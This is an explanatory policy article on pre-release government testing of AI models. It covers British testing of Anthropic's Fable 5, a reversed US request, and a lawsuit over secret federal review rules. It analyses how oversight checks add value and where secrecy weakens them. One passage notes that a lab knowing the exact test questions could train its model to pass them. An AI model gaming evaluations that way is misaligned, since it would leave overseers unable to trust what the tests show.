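Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. At some point the Trump administration asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with the institute, but it has since reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relays an October report in the Telegraph. The story gives no reason for the original request.

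This request removed a check while it lasted, and the government gave up nothing by making it. Suppose American and British testers would each find a particular fault 60 percent of the time. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 16 percent. Without the British testers, the chance of missing it rises to 40 percent. Testers who use similar methods tend to miss the same faults, so the real loss would be smaller. But the British institute, unlike American agencies, doesn't answer to the American president, and Britain gains little if an American company launches on time.

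The reversal allowed British testing again but did not require it. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had told developers that they must report security incidents involving their models, even those they would not have published themselves.

### Secret rules for federal testing

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the rules for reviewing models before release. An official acknowledged that the rules were unclassified but declined to "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, asked for them under freedom of information law and sued on 1 September when it didn't get them.

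The group wants to know which companies take part, how the government chooses the partners who get early access, and what law allows this, but it isn't asking for the classified tests. In its complaint, the group argues that secrecy hinders safety work. Independent researchers trying to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face can't tell whether the federal review looks for that kind of behaviour or conflicts with their own safeguards.

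By mid-September the government had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called them only "very partly" revealing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, including a seven-page document that appears to be the framework itself. One of the exemptions the government claimed for that document protects classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official had said in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

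The federal review adds a check by letting agencies examine a model before its public release. But because the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies test thoroughly or approve a favoured company's model after a quick look. Some secrecy is sensible, because a lab that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a hacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. Neither risk is a reason to hide how long a review lasts or who can extend it.

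These agencies withheld a seven-page set of rules even though they had no model of their own to protect. The lawsuit therefore gives reason to worry about the national project that the US-China commission proposed. If the government were also building the models, the same officials would be keeping its own test results secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both oversees the standard for what counts as a dangerous model and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so a lab couldn't easily pressure them to approve a model. But several rely on the Defense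 Department, which includes the National Security Agency, and they might find it much harder to tell the government that one of its tests was inadequate.
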